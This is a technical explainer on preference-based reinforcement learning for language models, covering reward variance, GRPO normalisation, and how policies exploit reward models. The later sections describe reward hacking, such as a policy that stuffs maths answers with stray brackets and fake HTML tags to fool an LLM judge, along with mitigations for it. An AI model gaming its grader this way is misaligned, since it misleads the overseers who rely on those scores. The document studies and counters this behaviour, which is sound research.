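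All the depth, normalisation and reset experiments above used a fixed reward function, so applying their results to preference learning, where the reward model is refit, is an inference. The effect on values suggests that a refit could be quite disruptive. With a discount factor of 0.99, if a new reward model raises the reward of every step by 0.1, the correct value of every state rises by $0.1/(1-0.99)$, or 10.

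Such a shift can happen even if the preferences don't change. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so when the segments have equal length, the average reward per step can drift from one refit to the next. This drift causes the large change in the targets' mean that Lyle and colleagues found harmful, and layer normalisation only partly protects against it. Subtracting the average reward over the stored steps after each refit would remove the drift. If all episodes have the same length, this wouldn't change which policy is best.

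Frequent small refits should also be less disruptive than rare large ones, if the result with gradually changed labels carries over. The two-layer policies and three-layer reward models common in this field are probably too shallow for the collapse that Creus Castanyer and colleagues saw in plain stacks. But a developer who wants a much deeper critic shouldn't rely on residual connections and layer normalisation alone, since they weren't enough for SAC even with a fixed reward.

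Resets look attractive here because they discard values that the critic learned under an outdated reward. But they have a drawback that doesn't exist in ordinary reinforcement learning. A freshly reset policy behaves almost randomly for a while, and annotators who make comparisons during that time spend their effort on behaviour that the finished policy will rarely produce. Pausing the comparisons until the policy has recovered would avoid this.

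In the contrastive experiments, deep networks explored more of their environment than shallow ones. If deeper policies did the same in preference-based control, annotators would have more varied behaviour to compare, which should improve the reward model. But the policy would also reach situations that no comparison has yet covered, where the learned reward is least reliable.

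## Why can a policy's gradient vanish when its layers work?

A language policy starts from a pretrained network whose residual connections already carry gradients well. The policy's gradient can still be close to zero if the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce. *Reward variance* measures how much the reward differs among the current policy's responses to one prompt. Some experiments on reward variance use preference training and others use other kinds of reinforcement learning, but none varies network depth.

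### Two responses with almost equal scores

Suppose a policy can give only two responses, A and B. The network produces one number for each, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$ into probabilities, $\pi_A = e^{z_A}/(e^{z_A}+e^{z_B})$ and $\pi_B = 1-\pi_A$. The expected reward is $J = \pi_A r_A + \pi_B r_B$, and its derivative with respect to A's logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_A} = \pi_A\,(r_A - J) = \pi_A\,\pi_B\,(r_A - r_B)$$

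If responses A and B each have probability one half and their rewards are 1.00 and 0.99, the gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}\,|r_A-r_B|$, or 0.005. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5. Plain gradient ascent with small steps therefore needs 100 times as many steps to make A 90% likely when the rewards are 0.01 apart as when they are 1 apart.

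The average reward doesn't affect the gradient. Rewards of 0.01 and 0.00 would give the same gradient of 0.0025, even though almost all of the possible reward would be left to gain. Depth doesn't help either, because backpropagation starts from these logit gradients. Perfect residual connections would deliver the same 0.0025 signal to the bottom layer unchanged.

Reward variance can also be low because the policy almost never produces the better response. If A has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, and B has a reward of 0, the gradient is about 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning on A would instead minimise $-\log \pi_A$, whose derivative with respect to A's logit is $-(1-\pi_A)$, or −0.999, so the same network would receive a gradient about a thousand times as large.

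### The theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the policy's expected reward on prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1, and let $L_{\text{out}}$ be the length of the response in tokens. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L_{\text{out}}\;\gamma(x;\theta)\;\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

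The factor $\gamma(x;\theta)$ comes from the Jacobian of the next-token logits with respect to the weights. It is the largest spectral norm of this Jacobian (the most the matrix can stretch any vector) over all positions and all possible partial responses.

Architecture affects the bound through $\gamma$, which depends on the product of the layers' Jacobians. If that product explodes, $\gamma$ is large and the bound no longer guarantees a small gradient. But if every response has the same reward, the gradient is zero whatever $\gamma$ is. The bound can also be large even when the gradient has vanished in part of the network, because $\gamma$ covers all the weights and the top layers can keep it large while the bottom layers receive almost no gradient.

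The exponent of 2/3 makes the problem look milder than it is. In the two-response example, with the logits as the weights, $\gamma$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ are both 1, so the bound is 0.18, while the actual gradient has length 0.0035. With the expected reward as a baseline, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of $2\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}$, which is proportional to the standard deviation and equals 0.01 in the example.

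Razin and colleagues extended their result to PPO. The same bound holds at the start of each PPO iteration. Later in the iteration, it gains a term that grows with the policy's distance from the version that generated the responses. Adam doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with low reward variance still contributes very little compared with the other prompts.

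### Experiments with small language models

To see how common the problem was, Razin and colleagues tested GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by current standards, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. The rewards came from automatic text metrics or learned models such as a sentiment classifier, not from human preferences. Three of the seven datasets had many prompts on which the pretrained model's reward was low and nearly constant. The model often continued the text of a question instead of answering it, and these continuations all scored about equally badly.

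Reinforcement learning changed the reward less on prompts whose rewards initially varied little than on others. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the later change in that reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods, but there the prompts with little reward variance mostly had high rewards already.

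Poor exploration could explain these results equally well, because a policy that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. Razin and colleagues therefore built three small classification tasks, using a simple network, an 18-layer residual network and a small BERT model. The tasks had so few labels that they could compute the exact expected gradient instead of estimating it from samples. They trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example. They then gave a reward of 1 to a single correct label and −1 to the rest, and for some examples the correct label was one the network had learned to give low probability.

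On those examples, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum from the same starting weights. The layers were therefore not the cause, since the same network learned once the loss provided a strong signal.

In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues also proved that the time to learn the correct label grows at least like $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ under reinforcement learning, but at most like $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$ under supervised fine-tuning. For a standard deviation of 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and 4.6, up to constants.

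The usual ways to strengthen a weak policy gradient failed on NarrativeQA. The table gives the best of three settings for each.

| Training | Final reward on training prompts |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.10 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.05 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 0.08 |
| Bonus for more random output | 0.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.54 |

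Part of the last gain comes from what the model learned from the example answers. But the further improvement from reinforcement learning was also 5 to 18 times as large as without the supervised stage, depending on how long that stage lasted and how many examples it used. A shorter supervised stage, with 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the steps, led to 96% of the final reward achieved with the full stage. This is a good reason to teach a model to follow instructions before training it against a reward model, which is the standard order.

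### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The 2023 experiments left out rewards learned from preferences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, addressed them directly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the gaps between them:

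$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

A reward model that scores the two mitochondria answers 1.00 and 0.99 ranks them correctly, as does one that scores them 1 and 0. But the first makes the objective almost flat, so any change to the policy barely changes the expected reward.

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which prevents this. The time needed for any fixed gain in reward, proxy or true, is at least proportional to

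$$\frac{1}{L^2\,J^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{1/3}}$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length and $J$ is the largest Jacobian norm of the logits during training. In principle, a network could escape a flat region if its Jacobian grew enough. Razin and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice, because variance predicted the speed of learning well in their experiments.

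They also prove that when each response has its own independent logit, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives a single good response a much higher score than all the others, so the policy moves towards that response and the other rankings hardly matter. Best-of-$n$ sampling, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

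In the main experiment, ArmoRM again served as the true reward and labelled the training pairs. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed in how many of their comparisons used the policy's own responses rather than UltraFeedback's. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and used each to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO. The table shows three of the five trained models and the two perfectly accurate rewards.

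| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. The advantage didn't last, because the true reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and could later fall.

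After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the compressed one accounts for much of accuracy's low correlation. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so we can't tell from those five which made learning faster. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that variance explains why policies learn faster from some ordinary reward models than from others.

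The reward model's layers could cause low reward variance, because responses whose final vectors lie close together must get similar scores. A deeper backbone might separate these vectors better or worse, but no experiment has tested this at a fixed model size.

### The best teacher depends on the policy

Reward variance is measured on the policy's own responses, so the same reward model can work for one policy but not another. For example, a reward model might separate good proofs from excellent ones but give every failed attempt the same low score. A strong policy would learn from it, but a weak policy that produces only failed attempts would get no gradient.

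Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark accuracy, 65.4 on RewardBench, and the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward but, because of its errors, not the largest gains in true reward.

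A developer therefore can't identify the best reward model for a particular policy by accuracy alone. Before training, they could sample a few responses per prompt from the policy and check the spread of their scores, which takes much less compute than a full run.

### High variance is not always better

In a follow-up from the same group, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that it matters which responses the variance comes from. They prove that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time if those responses start out more likely than the best one.

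For example, take a policy with three possible responses, each with its own logit:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Logit gradient | Logit gradient if the mediocre response scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.01 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.120 | −0.005 |
| Bad | 0.49 | 0 | −0.127 | −0.005 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre response's logit rises 16 times as fast as the excellent one's. As the policy concentrates on mediocre responses, the reward variance falls and the objective becomes flat. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of 0 prevents this, even though it lowers the initial standard deviation of the reward from 0.26 to 0.10. Reward variance at the start of training is therefore an imperfect predictor of how much a policy will improve.

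Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that count harmful ranking errors more heavily. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Experiments outside preference learning support the link between reward variance and gradient size. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks such as planning, mathematics and web navigation. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradient from each part of the objective. The gradient from the reward rose steadily with variance, while the gradients from the KL penalty and a bonus for randomness stayed the same. These two regularisation terms therefore made up most of the update on low-variance prompts, and the agents drifted towards reasoning that hardly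 depended on the prompt. Training only on the prompts with the highest variance improved performance across the tasks.

The way a developer combines scores also affects variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter language model to grade responses on several criteria. It reports a variance of 0.10 for the weighted average of the scores, compared with 0.17 for accuracy alone and 0.20 for instruction following alone. Averaging lowers the variance when responses that score higher on one criterion tend to score lower on another.

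### Dividing by the standard deviation

Multiplying every reward by 100 would enlarge the gradient, but it would enlarge the sampling noise just as much. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that such scaling did not change the pattern of their results. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rescales each prompt separately. It samples a group of responses to the prompt and gives response $i$ the weight

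$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This weight, called the advantage, replaces the reward in the score-function gradient.

If four responses to a prompt score 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, their mean is 0.995 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Four responses to another prompt that score 1, 1, 0 and 0 get the same advantages, so GRPO gives both prompts equal influence. In the two-response policy, dividing by 0.005 raises the logit gradient from 0.0025 to 0.5, which is also the gradient for rewards of 1 and 0 after they are divided by their standard deviation.

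Now suppose all four responses are equally good and the reward model scores the two longer ones 0.01 too high. This error produces advantages of ±0.005 without the division but ±1 with it, as large as if the two longer responses were perfect and the other two useless. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because the reward model makes the same mistake about length each time.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the squared advantages in a group of $G$ responses sum to $G-1$ if the standard deviation uses the usual sample formula, $\epsilon$ is zero and the rewards are not all equal. In a group of eight where one response scores higher than seven tied ones, the advantages are 2.47 and −0.35, however small the difference. With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a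 Tournament* (2026) points out.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards makes training more stable, since prompts with widely spread rewards no longer dominate the update. The division also weakens the 2025 result on flat objectives. If a reward model compresses all the scores for a prompt by the same factor, GRPO's advantages stay the same apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, so small gaps between an accurate model's scores no longer slow training. Learning then depends on whether those gaps are larger than the reward model's errors.

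*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Removing the division improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made the responses more diverse. With sparse, noiseless rewards, the division made little difference. This fits the error argument, although removing the division also changes the step size and the balance between prompts.

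Developers can choose among several compromises. The table assumes that the standard deviation across the whole batch is 0.5.

| Method | Divisor | Advantages when scores are 0.01 apart | Advantages when scores are 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The group's standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |
| Dr. GRPO | None | ±0.005 | ±0.5 |
| Batch scaling | The batch's standard deviation | ±0.01 | ±1 |

Batch scaling keeps the overall step size steady while giving more weight to prompts with clear differences, which seems safer with a noisy reward model. Another variant, DAPO, drops groups whose rewards are all equal, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. This works well when a checker marks answers right or wrong. But a learned reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so DAPO would keep the group with the 0.01 gap.

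If all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, changing the divisor cannot produce a gradient. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial failures to a group of correct answers. With eight correct answers, adding one failure gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives it 0.97. More failures would raise the advantage further, but the larger advantages did not improve performance.

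### Telling a flat reward from gradient loss across layers

Both faults can appear in a training log as a small gradient norm and a reward that doesn't rise. The policy gradient for the weights of layer $\ell$ helps to separate them:

$$g_\ell = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The advantages $A_i$ are the same for every layer, so making them all 100 times smaller makes the gradient 100 times smaller in every layer. When gradients shrink on the way down, the bottom layers lose much more than the top ones. This suggests four measurements:

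| Measurement | Flat reward | Gradient loss across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of raw scores for one prompt | Close to zero | Can be normal |
| Gradient of one response's log-probability, layer by layer | Normal in all layers | Shrinks towards the bottom |
| Policy gradient after replacing the scores with +1 and −1 | Recovers in all layers | Bottom layers stay weak |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts | Learns quickly | Learns slowly or not at all |

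The raw scores are essential when training with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so a nearly flat reward can still produce a healthy gradient norm. Gradients should also be recorded before Adam rescales them. The layer-by-layer profile should be compared with that of the same model under a supervised loss, since gradients differ between early and late layers even in a healthy Pre-LN network. A network can have both a flat reward and poor gradient flow through its layers, in which case replacing the scores would raise the gradient everywhere but leave the bottom layers relatively weak.

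A low standard deviation in the scores is harmless if all the responses are already excellent. The average score from a Bradley–Terry reward model can't show whether they are, because only differences between scores are meaningful. The developer can instead score a known good answer and a known bad one to the same prompt. If the good answer scores far above everything the policy produces, the policy rarely reaches good answers, and supervised fine-tuning on similar good answers should help. If the good and bad answers score almost the same, the reward model needs training on better comparisons, since dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would mostly amplify the reward model's errors.

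## What happens to the gradient when a policy exploits its reward model?

A flat reward leaves the policy with almost no gradient. When a reward model instead scores a few responses far higher than they deserve, a policy that finds them gets a strong gradient in the wrong direction. The experiments on this problem train small language models, some against reward models learned from preferences and some against a language model used as a judge. None of these experiments varies depth, so the evidence on whether depth makes a network more sensitive comes from image classifiers, random networks and language-model pretraining.

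### How a policy finds the mistakes

Ordinary policy updates exploit a reward model's errors because they make high-scoring responses more likely, whether quality or error produced the score. The proxy reward is the true reward, or quality, plus an error. If quality and error are independent across a policy's responses and each has a standard deviation of 1, the response with the highest proxy reward out of eight scores about 2.0 above the average, and on average half of that lead is error. If training later reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.3 while the errors stay as large, error accounts for 92% of the lead.

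One response can also take over quickly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a policy that learned to fill its answers to maths problems with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the language model that graded them. Take a policy that can give only a plain answer, with a score of 1, or the same answer with stray tags, with a score of 3. The formula for two responses from the last section gives these gradients:

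| Share of answers with tags | Average proxy reward | Gradient of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 3.00 | 0.002 |

The gradient norm grows 250-fold while the tags spread, then returns to its original size even though almost every answer now exploits the judge. A spike can therefore warn of exploitation while it is taking hold, but a small norm afterwards doesn't mean that the policy is safe. Ackermann and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, which preserves the size of the score gap. The warning is weaker with standard GRPO because it hides the size of that gap.

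Larger reward models have such mistakes too. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to produce poor, unusual responses that score highly. The policy found such responses even for Nvidia's 96-layer Nemotron 340B reward model. Retraining reward models on these responses reduced exploitation.

### Why a narrow peak suggests an error

Finding most mistakes in a reward model requires new labels, but narrow peaks are an exception. If adding an empty pair of brackets to an answer raises its score by 2, we know the increase is wrong without having to judge either answer, because no reader would care about the brackets.

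The argument needs the true reward to change smoothly. The usual way to state this is to call the true reward $R^*$ *Lipschitz*, which means that there is a limit $L$ on its slope:

$$|R^*(a_1) - R^*(a_2)| \le L\,\|a_1 - a_2\|$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are two responses (or actions) to the same prompt. If the proxy reward changes much faster than this between two similar responses, it is wrong about at least one of them.

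Ackermann and colleagues want a policy that scores well and stays where the reward model is accurate. Ideally, they would subtract the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses from the objective, but computing that loss would take fresh comparisons at every step. They subtract the squared norm of the policy gradient instead:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

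In this section, $\phi$ is the policy's weights, $J$ is the expected proxy reward, and $\gamma$ is the penalty strength. Their justification for the swap has three steps.

### Step one: flat maxima in the weights

A maximum is flat if changing the weights by any vector of length up to $\mathcal{E}$ lowers the expected proxy reward by at most a small amount $\hat L$. Penalising the gradient norm is a known way to steer training towards flat maxima.

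The gradient at the exact top of a peak is zero however narrow the peak is, so the penalty works only because noisy training never settles exactly there. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, a peak with a curvature of 100 has a gradient of 10, while one with a curvature of 1 has a gradient of 0.1, so the penalty makes the narrow peak much less attractive.

### Step two: robust actions

The second step assumes a policy like a robot controller's, which computes a mean action and adds Gaussian noise $Z$ with a fixed spread. Changing the weights shifts the mean action. If small changes in the weights don't reduce the reward much, then small shifts of the action, up to some distance $D$, don't either.

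The step also assumes that the proxy reward is smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. (This is neither the KL coefficient nor the constant in the over-optimisation curves.) The slope of the proxy at the mean action is then at most

$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

Two actions form a sharp pair if they are at most $\delta$ apart and their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. At least one action in any sharp pair must be more than $r = (K/\delta - G)/\beta$ from the mean action, so the probability of drawing a sharp pair is at most $2P(\|Z\|>r)$.

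Suppose there is one action dimension, $\beta = 1$, $D = 0.2$, the noise level is 0.1, and a slope above 0.6 counts as sharp. If the reward falls by at most 0.02 within distance $D$, then $G$ is 0.28 and $r$ is 0.32, or 3.2 standard deviations of the noise, so at most 0.3% of pairs can be sharp. If the reward can fall by 0.08, $r$ shrinks to 0.02 and the bound rises above 100%, so it no longer limits the share of sharp pairs.

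The policy's layers affect $D$ through the Jacobian of the mean action with respect to the weights, which determines how far a weight change moves the action. Ackermann and colleagues bound $D$ from above by $\mathcal{E}$ times the Jacobian's largest singular value. But a guarantee needs a lower bound, which depends on the smallest singular value, because the flat region has to cover action shifts in every direction. They assume that the Jacobian can produce a shift in every direction, so the smallest singular value isn't zero, but it could be tiny. A policy with a badly conditioned Jacobian could therefore be flat in its weights and still sit on a narrow peak.

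### Step three: the bound on excess loss

The third step connects sharp pairs with the reward model's accuracy. If two actions are within $\delta$ of each other, their true rewards differ by at most $L\delta$, so an annotator prefers either of them with a probability of at most $\sigma(L\delta)$. On a sharp pair, the reward model gives one of them a probability above $\sigma(K)$. When $K > L\delta$, this overconfidence has a minimum cost:

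$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\text{proxy}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(R^*) \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

The left-hand side is the excess Bradley–Terry loss, which is the loss above that of a perfect reward model. With $K = 2$ and $L\delta = 0.2$, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.55. If a tenth of the policy's pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

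The three steps support the claim that a sharp peak means an error, but they don't guarantee that the reward is accurate in a flat region. Step two shows that flat maxima have few sharp pairs, and step three shows that many sharp pairs imply a high loss. With few sharp pairs, the lower bound on the loss is close to zero, but the loss can still be high for other reasons. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their method avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong.

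### Why the assumptions fit text poorly

A language policy isn't Gaussian, because it has no average answer to add noise to. A smooth proxy is also hard to define, because there is no continuous path from one word to the next. Ackermann and colleagues discuss both problems and rely on experiments to show that the method works for text.

The Lipschitz assumption is the most doubtful, because it depends on what counts as a small distance. The two Go functions that Xie and colleagues describe differ by one letter, and only one of them works. The true reward therefore changes sharply with a one-letter edit, and an accurate reward model's output must too. The stray HTML tags are also a small edit, but the sharp change they cause in the reward model's output is an error.

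Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the hidden space of the language model being trained, where responses with similar meanings should lie close together. That would help with the HTML tags but perhaps not with the Go functions, whose vectors may be almost identical too. The reward model's own final vectors would be useless because the score is a linear function of them and so can't have a narrow peak in that space. Ackermann and colleagues concede that in mathematics the true reward may be nonzero only for the one correct answer in the right format, and such a reward isn't continuous under any reasonable distance.

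Another option is to measure the distance between policies instead of between texts. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for policies whose reward stays high throughout a KL neighbourhood, which is well defined for any language model. It aims to keep a policy's behaviour intact during later fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether this kind of flatness prevents exploitation.

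### The finite-difference update

Computing the gradient of $\|\nabla J\|^2$ exactly would require second derivatives. *Gradient regularisation* approximates it with two ordinary gradients. Let $\mathcal{L} = -J$ be the loss. The algorithm computes the gradient, takes a tiny step in the direction that makes the loss worse, and computes the gradient again:

$$g_1 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi), \qquad g_2 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi + \varepsilon g_1), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\left[g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)\right]$$

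Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $(g_2 - g_1)/\varepsilon$ is approximately the gradient of $\tfrac12\|g_1\|^2$. This version is from the published code. The formula in the paper has $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma$, so the same $\gamma$ gives a different strength in each. The experiments use $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and compute the second gradient after changing only the Transformer blocks, not the embeddings or the output layer.

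In the maths experiments, $\gamma$ is also 0.001, so apart from clipping, the update is $g_2$. This is nearly the same as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method that descends along the gradient computed at a nearby point with higher loss. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also applies SAM to reinforcement learning, but to improve a model's reasoning.

The extra gradient adds little to training time. In one maths experiment, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

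Ackermann and colleagues reuse the first set of responses to compute $g_2$, which avoids generating a second set. In the policy with two responses, the advantages sum to zero, so reusing the responses makes $g_2$ equal to $g_1$ and the penalty disappears. In a deep network some penalty remains, partly because the logits are a curved function of the weights, but it differs from the penalty in the theory.

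Ackermann and colleagues tested two versions closer to the theory on Pythia 1B, with one run for each of four values of $\gamma$. One version generated new responses, and the other reweighted the old ones by how much more or less likely the changed weights made them. Plain reuse had the highest best win rate, at 58.4%, against 54.6% with reweighting and 53.0% with new responses. They attribute the low win rate with new responses to extra sampling noise. That may be right, but the result still counts slightly against the theory, because this version followed it most closely.

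### Tracking the gradient norm

To test the link between gradients and accuracy, Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B reward model as the true reward, first to label about 278,000 pairs for training smaller reward models and later to score the policies.

Because the true reward was available, the reward model's accuracy could be measured on the policy's current responses. Sharpness was measured as the largest fall in proxy reward across 32 random changes to the policy's weights. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient norm spiked early, while the reward was rising quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the Bradley–Terry loss all fell together.

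This fits the theory, but it comes from only one run, and three quantities can fall together without one causing another. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the reward model's confidence as well as its accuracy. If a policy's responses become more alike, the score gaps between them shrink and wrongly ranked pairs add less to the loss, even if the reward model ranks no more pairs correctly.

A more direct result comes from a Qwen2.5 0.5B policy that Ackermann and colleagues trained on the same task. Stronger gradient regularisation led to a lower Bradley–Terry loss. With strong regularisation, the loss fell below its value at the start of training, which they didn't observe with a KL penalty or with reference resets.

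### Reference resets

The run with Pythia 1B used *reference resets*, which replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy at regular intervals, here every 200 steps. After each reset, the policy can keep moving without being penalised for the distance it has already covered. Ackermann and colleagues took the method from earlier work on reasoning and argue that it implicitly regularises the gradient, because training continues after the reward has levelled off and the gradient norm keeps falling.

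The table shows how often Skywork's reward model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary:

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 percentage points and made no real difference to the fourth. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained without them.

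The simplest explanation would be that resets weaken the KL penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. Five rounds with a coefficient of 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one long round with 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings. The proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. No fixed coefficient matched the resets, and neither did one that decreased on the same schedule.

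The route to the optimum therefore matters, which counts against the simple explanation. This doesn't prove that flatness is the reason, because runs with resets also have a much stronger penalty within each round, which keeps every stage of training close to a policy that already worked. Adding resets to DPO barely helped, with changes of −1.4 to +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with peaks to avoid.

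### Gradient regularisation in place of the KL penalty

The main preference experiment used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing assistants. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers against reference answers. Gradient regularisation replaced the KL penalty completely.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
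| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but its margin over the KL penalty was under two points for the smaller models. For the 1.5B model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process three times, including supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. Win rates varied much more between repetitions than between methods, and those with a KL penalty were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time and averaged 32.6% against 30.4%. But with the most accurate reward model, reference resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient regularisation. This makes sense if gradient regularisation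 helps mainly by avoiding errors in the reward model, since an accurate reward model has fewer of them.

The main results don't include gradient regularisation on the summarisation task. In the test of reused responses, which used the same task and the same Pythia 1B model, its win rate was 58.4%. That is below the 62.2% with an ordinary KL penalty and far below the 78.1% with resets. The runs may have differed in length or tuning, but the comparison makes it hard to call gradient regularisation better in general.

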